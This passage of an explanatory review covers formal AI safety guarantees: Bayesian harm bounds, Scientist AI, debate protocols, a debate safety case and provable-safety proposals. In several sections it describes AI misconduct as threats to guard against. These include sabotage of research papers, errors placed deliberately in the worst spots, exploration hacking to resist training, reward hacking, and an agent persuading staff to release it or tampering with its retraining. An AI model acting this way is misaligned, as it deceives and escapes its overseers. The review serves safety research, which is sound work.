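All three methods require posterior probabilities for a list of theories that includes the true one. This is easy with 1,024 theories about a gambling machine. For a chatbot or a robot in a city, nobody can write a list that includes a correct theory of everything relevant, and nobody could update the probabilities even with such a list.

A learner may never settle on a theory if the true one is not on its list. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin, where the only theories on the list are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it does so 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. As the tosses continue, the lead of heads over tails wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner keeps switching between near certainty in one theory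 and near certainty in the other.

For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. The bound then describes those theories, which may be wrong about harm. They also suggest using partial theories that cover only what matters for a decision, and training neural networks to estimate the posteriors. But an agent might then learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

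Another response is to do without posteriors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that taking a mentor's action from one situation in another adds risk at most in proportion to the distance between the two. Their learner mostly follows a version of Hedge, but asks the mentor when a situation is too far from those it has already asked about.

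The total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help both tend to zero if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is learnable when no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a condition, any learner whose rate of asking tends to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. Their 2025 paper extends the positive result to learners that must also earn high rewards.

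This is an advance because the learner can handle situations that never repeat exactly, but the limits can shrink extremely slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the 2024 paper's limit on the extra risk takes about 2 million times as many steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving its limit on the rate of asking takes about 4 trillion times as many. The result also still assumes a form of realisability, because the mentor's policy has to belong to the known class.

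### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", the most ambitious attempt to make the Bayesian approach practical. The system is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals, and one intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing it. Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the system was still under construction in November 2026.

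*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements in ordinary language. The training data separates claims from facts. For example, "Dr Smith wrote that the drug is safe" is a fact about Dr Smith, and the network has to infer whether the drug is safe. Training rewards the network for matching the posterior, not for the effects of its answers on the world. Before releasing an answer, separate software uses the network to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

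An approximate network could still underestimate harm in exactly the pattern that leads to disaster. The main theorem limits the chance of this:

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R.

Untrained networks with random weights can be grouped by how far they are from the correct posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. With these definitions, the proof is a few lines of algebra, so the guarantee depends on whether both numbers are small.

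Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the network supervises a mental health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users, but only if the network makes 100 wrong safety judgements about each. If 1 per cent of networks make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so small because the example does. If 1 network in 1,000 failed to recognise slow manipulation, that network might get all 10,000 judgements wrong for the same reason, and R could be around 1 in 1,000. Shared mistakes also limit what voting among models can achieve.

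The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous networks. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system trained to please its users, but it doesn't give a value for C. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Experiments could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but finding none would not prove it.

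They also reply to the objection that exact posteriors are unattainable, arguing that approximation errors call for wider safety margins but don't give the network a motive to steer the world. This addresses the worry about hidden goals but doesn't limit ordinary errors, for which the paper has only an asymptotic guarantee that the network approaches the posterior with enough computation. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior itself, so a hazard that the data does not reveal would not count. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built on the predictor.

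## AI debate, from a theorem about honesty to a safety case

A learner that improves with every mistake needs someone to point out the mistakes. People can do this for a message filter, but they may be unable to tell whether a large program written by an AI system has a hidden fault, or whether a research paper written by one reaches the right conclusion. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges only a small part of the argument.

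Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a system that writes software. An opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. After another exchange, the only open question is how the version of the library in use behaves, which a person can check without reading the program.

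Both systems receive rewards for winning. If every false answer has a flaw that the opponent can show the judge, the best strategy is to tell the truth. The 2018 paper proved a result of this kind for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors, which is why RSA encryption is secure. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but the opponent can only guess which one to dispute. The debater then divides the disputed range into ten again. Narrowing the range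 to a single number takes about 300 rounds, and the chance that the opponent guesses right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find, even though both can tell it has one. The researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up naturally in experiments.

A 2024 protocol avoids obfuscation by making the first debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any step. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose most of the efficiency that debate was supposed to bring.

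### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, first published in 2025, gives the opponent an easier task. The first system, the prover, still splits its claim into sub-claims. The second, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and a person judges the final one.

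With the ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 90 per cent while still holding that one of them is false. The prover can't find the false one either, so it will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. After the next split, the error is about 1 point. A prover therefore gains little from an argument with a flaw that even it can't find.

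An estimator could also defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on every part of the argument. To prevent this, the theorem requires stability, measured by a number ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρx. A proof with 99 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 99, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step could add up to 99 per cent. A conclusion that rests on a clear majority of many studies has a much lower ρ. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and suggest that software could check mathematical proofs instead.

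For a debate with d rounds, the main result is that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that

- training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing its strategy;
- the prover can answer every sub-claim that might come up, and its arguments are ρ-stable, with each condition failing on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions.

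These conditions are strict. For an accuracy of 95 per cent with ρ = 4 and five rounds, ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ is about 2.4 in a million. The amount of computation the estimator needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With 99 sub-claims this factor is about 10⁸⁹, so the theorem is useful only when each split has a few sub-claims.

The guarantee is an average over questions from one source, and it doesn't identify which 5 per cent of answers are wrong. The 2025 version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected.

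### Checking one paper in 99

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds for each question separately. The prover first states its answer, and then each round has three steps.

1. The prover splits its current claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. A rule that everyone accepted in advance combines the labels, and the result has to match the prover's claim.
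2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to false labels. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, the prover loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. This sub-claim and its label become the prover's claim in the next round.

After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. The prover wins if its label was right.

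Li and colleagues' example is a research paper that makes a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose the prover labels 66 of 99 papers, or two thirds, as correct and supporting it. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers really meet that description, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance of finding a false label, which is slightly more than 1/4.

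If the prover instead claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false label is enough to change the majority. A random pick would find it only one time in 50. The sensitivity check is meant to rule out arguments like this.

The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, assigns a weight to each sub-claim. Any set of false labels that could overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 false labels to overturn the conclusion, so each paper needs a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. The false claim about the prime number would also fail the check, because one false range overturns the conclusion,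 so the ten ranges have a sensitivity of ten.

The opponent picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, which makes the proof short. If the prover's claim is false, its false labels must be enough to overturn the conclusion, because with correct labels the rule would have given the right answer. The false labels therefore have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, and the opponent picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The prover then has to defend a false label in the next round, where the same argument applies. So

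P(prover with a false answer loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

The table shows what this means for splits into 99 sub-claims with a sensitivity limit of 4.

| Rounds | Sub-claims at the bottom of the full argument | Minimum chance of exposing a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

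With five rounds, exposing a false answer takes on the order of 4⁵, or about a thousand, debates, instead of 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, checks. But a thousand debates is still a lot for one question. If developers run only one debate per question in training, a prover that always lies might lose only about once in a thousand debates, so training would do little to change its behavior.

An honest prover always wins if it has an argument within the sensitivity limit and can label every sub-claim correctly. The opponent doesn't need to know which labels are false, so for a rule as simple as a majority vote, ordinary software could play the opponent. The opponent's strategy also works against any prover, whereas the estimator's best strategy in the 2025 protocol depends on what the prover does. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training more stable.

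### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same information. Suppose that every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that all the claims at the bottom are different. Then any checking procedure that is wrong with a probability of at most e, where e is below one half, needs at least

(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

human judgements. With ρ = 4, five rounds and an error probability of 5 per cent, that is about 920. The count includes any judgements that the opponent obtains for itself. The bound holds even if the opponent is honest and the judge can see the whole argument.

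This is because a procedure with few judgements leaves most of the bottom claims unexamined. Li and colleagues show that reversing the answers to some set of these claims would overturn the conclusion, and that a procedure with m judgements has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of examining at least one claim in that set. If m is small relative to ρᵈ, the procedure will usually give the same verdict whether the conclusion is true or false.

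So better rules for the debate can't make a highly sensitive argument easy to check. But the proof assumes that the only way to learn what a person would conclude is to ask them. In other areas of computer science, researchers got around similar limits by using the internal structure of the program that gives the answers. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but leave open whether some other assumption about it would help. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead studies how much of the debate the judge has to read, and finds that a very small part can be enough even for complex tasks.

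### The safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what one might look like for a system trained through debate. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The sketch's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger the sketch examines is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

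The central evidence is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that training will meet a specification given enough resources, which here include good human data. UK AISI says in its research agenda that experiments on current models may be weak evidence about much more capable ones, and that full formal verification may be too hard. An asymptotic guarantee can apply to models that nobody has built yet. The institute wants to combine these guarantees with experiments, and says it is far from having a complete safety case of this type.

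The sketch depends on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. After release, the error rate stays below a limit ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. They give some help with the first and almost none with the other two.

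### Whether training finds the honest strategy

For the first claim, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, as long as each split has few parts. They don't show how to find it. Their proof constructs it with a training procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the right answers. Buhl and colleagues point out that efficient methods exist for solving small games of the same type, but accept that this is weak evidence about neural networks.

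Experiments provide some encouragement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, but fell as training went on without one. This matters because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

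But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this by default unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem but prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws. The experiment also allowed only one criticism per solution, so it did not test the repeated splitting that the theorems rely on.

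A more capable model might avoid the equilibrium on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform selectively. These models resisted further training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. The paper also reports that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but not that any model has done it spontaneously in a real training run.

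Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards, and admit that nobody knows how to get them. They suggest several approaches, such as training the opponent further while keeping the prover fixed, to see whether the prover's reward falls. They argue that getting these guarantees is a better-defined problem than detecting whether a model is scheming. In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch, a critic replied that it could be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. A model might contain a password that a person could check in a second but that trial and error in training would never find. The model would reveal it only if it were already disposed to share its information with people.

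Li and colleagues' protocol reduces this problem. If software plays the opponent, only the prover needs training, and a lying prover loses at the stated rate whatever it has learned. Holding back its best arguments then makes the prover less useful but doesn't help it get false answers accepted. For this to work, developers would have to run enough debates on each question, and the judges would have to be right.

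### Judges who make the same mistake

The second claim is about correct answers, but the theorems define a correct answer through human judgement. They guarantee that a short debate agrees with an infeasibly long process in which people judge every branch of the full argument. Buhl and colleagues list ways even this process could be wrong. A debater might use a word in different senses in two sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice. Some true statements also rest on long experience and are hard to defend step by step, and such statements may be common in research.

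The theorems assume that human judges are always right about the final claims. Even small random errors are a problem for Li and colleagues' protocol. If a judge wrongly rejected one true claim in a thousand, an honest prover would lose at least one of the 3,067 debates in the table's last row about 95 per cent of the time, the same rate the protocol guarantees for a dishonest prover. The protocol would need fewer rounds, more reliable judges or several judgements of each final claim.

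Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, and worry more about systematic ones. The prover chooses how to split a claim, so if judges are wrong about 1 per cent of all possible sub-claims, a capable prover could look for arguments that end in that 1 per cent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured how well judges identify the true statement in a debate. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. In the consultancy test,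 a single model argued for one statement, sometimes the false one.

| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but even the best groups were wrong about a third of the time, compared with half for a judge who flips a coin. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. These judges read a whole short debate on a difficult subject, while in the theorems they judge only one simple claim at the end. Their error rate there should be lower, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

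*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weaker model labels a stronger model's answers more accurately when it also reads a critic's argument. The paper also cites earlier measurements in which debate did better than three other oversight games, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used debates with known answers to study whether deliberate rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage. It notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

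UK AISI's proposed remedy is to assume that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions, and to design protocols that report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the answer. A critic in the comments on the UK AISI post doubted that this would be enough, because debates could lead judges to unfamiliar philosophical questions, where people reason slowly and often accept bad arguments. A member of the team replied that Newton's laws are wrong at very high speeds, but even before anyone had a better theory, physicists could tell where the laws had been tested. A debate protocol could similarly detect that a question lies outside the range where human judgement is reliable, and give no answer. The critic considered philosophy much less orderly than physics. The team member also accepted that the remedy would fail if success required answers to those questions.

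### Errors in the worst possible places

The sketch's third claim, that the error rate stays low after release, depends on continued training. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the company retrains the system at regular intervals. This resembles the guarantees for learners that correct themselves after each mistake, which also hold when the source of the inputs changes. Continued training works only while the first two claims remain true, because a debate that rewards wrong answers would train the system to give more of them.

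The fourth claim must address a weakness in any guarantee that permits a fraction ε of failures. Standard learning theory treats these failures as random, but UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced system could choose where they occur.

Suppose the research agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 1 per cent, and sabotage requires five particular actions to go wrong. If errors fall at random, the chance that all five go wrong is 1 in 10 billion. An agent that chooses its errors can get all five wrong and make another 95 without exceeding the 1 per cent limit. If the limit applies only to the average over many runs, the agent could complete 99 runs without error and make every action in the next one harmful, unless the retraining stops it in time.

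Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every permitted error does as much harm as possible. They argue that the agent is still safe if sabotage requires more bad actions than the error rate allows in a single run, which in the example means more than 100. Several precautions are supposed to raise the number required. The company uses a paper only if it passes a series of separate debates, and the reset between runs makes it harder for the agent to spread a plan over several runs. But a flaw that judges systematically overlook would pass every debate, and copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. People estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires by thinking through possible attacks, so this part of the safety case depends on expert judgement instead of a theorem.

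Buhl and colleagues also hope that judges will miss minor errors more often than severe ones, in which case the remaining failures would do little harm. That is plausible for unintended errors, but a system that aimed to cause harm would look for severe errors that judges miss.

### Why the sketch covers only low-stakes settings

A low-stakes setting is one in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let L be the largest loss from any single decision, k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most roughly proportional to

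L × k × √T.

A hundred times as many decisions would therefore increase this limit only tenfold. Because the training signal in debate is imperfect, the sketch allows for a further loss proportional to L × ε × T. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the errors it permits eventually make up most of the total loss allowed.

In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can cause a catastrophe. Retraining the system afterwards would be too late, so the third claim fails, and the fourth fails by definition. In the theorem's error rate, the catastrophe would be one error among many thousands of correct answers.

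Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the system acts, which would catch some errors in time. They also argue that some important uses could be low-stakes, particularly early research on making later systems safe. They may be underestimating the risks even there. When a critic in the UK AISI comments predicted that a capable system would persuade people to let it out of the data centre, a member of the team agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest. The agent might persuade people to relax the restrictions, or it might tamper with its own retraining. The team had spent less time on this claim because they eventually want to replace it with an argument for high-stakes settings.

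### An objection from safety engineers

Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and other industries have written safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these with the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed, and finds that AI researchers mostly try to justify the release of a finished system. In other industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because engineers reduced the dangers at each stage of development, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence.

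This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch's main evidence concerns the design of the training and it includes supervision after release. But Feakins and colleagues also want developers to start with a systematic list of hazards, reduce each one as far as is reasonably practicable, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. The sketch names three dangers from the agent, analyses only sabotage in detail, and leaves open what value of ε would be acceptable.

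That choice is difficult because safety engineers define risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm, while ε measures only how often the system is wrong.

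## The proposal to require proofs before deployment

A proved limit on the probability of harm would come closer to what safety engineers mean by risk. Some researchers want developers to provide one before they deploy any AI system that could do serious damage. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers of the riskiest systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Both also co-wrote the 2024 paper, as did Yoshua Bengio, whose Bayesian limit on harm belongs to the same family.

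### A gatekeeper for a DNA machine

Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA screening among their examples. Suppose an AI system designs DNA sequences for medical research and sends them to a laboratory machine that makes DNA to order. Nearly all of the sequences are harmless, but one could belong to a dangerous virus, so a gatekeeper program checks every order first. The check would have three parts.

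The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's output affects the world. Here it relates DNA sequences to the diseases they could cause. Where scientists are unsure, it can give a range of probabilities, and the guarantee then has to hold across the whole range.

The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that an order has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious illness.

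The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that each order meets the specification according to the world model. It can do this without information about how the AI system generated the sequence.

In the formal definition, π is the system's way of acting and m is the world model. The specification assigns the pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

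Such a proof is about the model, so a limit on real harm also requires a limit on the model's mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong about any one order with probability at most q. If the verifier has proved that n orders are harmless according to the model, they are all harmless in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 orders but only 37 per cent for a million.

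If the proof itself allows a small chance p of harm from each order, an order can do harm either because the model is wrong or because that small chance comes true. Therefore

P(harm from n orders) ≤ n × (p + q).

For 1,000 orders, with p at 1 in 10 million and q at 1 in a million, the limit is 0.11 per cent. A perfect proof, with p = 0, would lower it only to 0.10 per cent.

Almost everything here depends on q, which somebody has to estimate. By the 3/n rule, showing that q is below 1 in a million would require checking the effects of 3 million orders. Even then, the result would cover only orders from the same source, not ones that an attacker chooses.

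Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The table gives examples from their scales.

| Part | Near the bottom | Further up | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, such as safe distances between cars | A complete description of everything people might want |
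| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Asymptotic guarantees, like the one in the debate safety case, rank just above the middle of the verifier scale. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require one of the top three levels, all of which give a bound after a finite amount of checking.

### The case for proofs

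The argument starts from the weakness of testing. Experts examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The bridge example is a good argument for quantitative models, though bridge engineers rely on calculated loads and safety margins more than on formal proofs.

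Tegmark and Omohundro add that proofs are easy to check, however hard they are to find. One proof checker is only about 300 lines of code. Even a superintelligent system can't prove something false, so people could accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. In their plan, neural networks discover useful methods, and AI then rewrites these methods as ordinary software with a proof attached. Computer chips would not run powerful software without such a proof. DNA machines and drones would have similar checks, so a terrorist would have to get past several. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, with hardware enforcing the requirement.

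Their argument that nothing else will work relies on a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find. The argument is sound for a completely specified machine. But a proof can be far too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof isn't necessarily unsafe. A proof also doesn't rule out failures that the description of the machine leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

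One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate enough world models must be possible. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

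The best reply from the proposal's supporters is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. Regulators and the public could then challenge the assumptions and debate the specification. Rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections support nuclear treaties. Once good specifications and tools exist, verifying each new system should cost less.

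### Estimates or guarantees

In a 2024 essay on an AI safety forum, a critic argued that no physical technology comes with a proof of the kind these papers describe. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so if they were practical, somebody would already sell drones or DNA machines that had them.

The essay's main example is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out internal flaws in the landing software, but the tool proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

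Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The critic concluded that models of the physical world give estimates rather than guarantees.

This is largely right about present technology. The closest counterexamples are proofs about driving and about landing aircraft, and they depend on assumptions about braking or on a measured rate of perception errors.

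A specialist in formal verification replied that the critic had misdescribed the 2024 proposal, which allows a failure rate above zero. The specification can set a maximum probability of harm, and the verifier can be a procedure that calculates the actual probability with a known margin of error. The critic answered that only near-certainty would be useful against the threats that matter most, and asked for a counterexample.

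If a gatekeeper missed 1 per cent of dangerous orders at random, an attacker who placed 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If it missed 1 in a million, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. A guarantee can therefore be useful without being perfect, but the failure rate has to be tiny and has to hold for orders that an attacker chooses. The critic also suspected that even a weak guarantee would need nearly as much detailed modelling as a strong one. That seems plausible for new viruses, but less so for machines designed to be predictable.

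A researcher who co-wrote both papers accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to use. But the researcher argued that past experience might be a poor guide, because AI was about to become much better at mathematics and attackers much more capable.

### Does the world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software testing tool with about a million users, made three related objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but thinks many papers promise too much.

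His first objection is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The second is that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the effort on listing specific threats and working out how each could happen. He estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

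The same supporter of both papers replied that nobody needs to verify the weights, because the gatekeeper checks only the AI system's proposed solution and the proof that comes with it. This answers the first objection, provided that every route from the AI system to the world goes through a gatekeeper.

The supporter said that, for DNA, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. The plan was never to calculate which sequences are safe. This is a much easier problem, since the world model has to describe a machine instead of a human body. But the critics had reason to read the papers differently. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI designer would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans", and the 2024 example calls for a limit on the risk of any given sequence. The narrower version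 is also less useful, because researchers often want sequences that nobody has made before, and the board would have to review each one. The proof would still be valid if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake.

Omohundro wants a similar division by level for self-driving cars. Manufacturers would supply a certificate for each level of the system, which a computer could check. Effective methods already exist for many of the lower levels, such as chips and operating systems. The world model is also simplest at these levels.

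Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is to proposals to replace general AI agents with verified tools. He expects machine learning to outperform hand-specified software at many tasks, so developers who accept the restriction would fall behind. A tool can also become an agent with very little extra code if somebody repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries it out. The supporter's answer is to control the infrastructure so that dangerous machines won't act without a proof, which requires nearly every maker of such machines to take part.

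### What cheaper proofs change

Both papers relied on AI to find most of the proofs. In 2023 the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite was a system that proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in one standard collection. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem since 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026).

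Verified software has been rare because, although proofs were always easy to check, specialists had to write them, often over many years. AI can now do a growing share of that work, so the verifier requires much less human labor.

Better provers do little to improve the world model or the specification. The local smoothing conjecture needs no world model because it is not about the physical world, and mathematicians had already stated it exactly. For the DNA machine, nobody has an exact definition of a harmful sequence, and no proof can establish how a new virus behaves in human cells. In the formula for harm, better provers therefore reduce p but not q.

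In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann also expects that as proofs scale up, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. AI can help with these too, for example by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two of them conflict. But checking a world model takes experiments and judgement, whereas a short program can check a proof on its own.

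Better provers may not help much with neural networks either. Gross and colleagues suspected that, even for small networks, there is often no short explanation of why unexplained errors stay small. If so, even a better AI prover couldn't find a short proof. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid this problem by turning what networks learn into ordinary code. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, illustrates the limits of this idea with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way they do.

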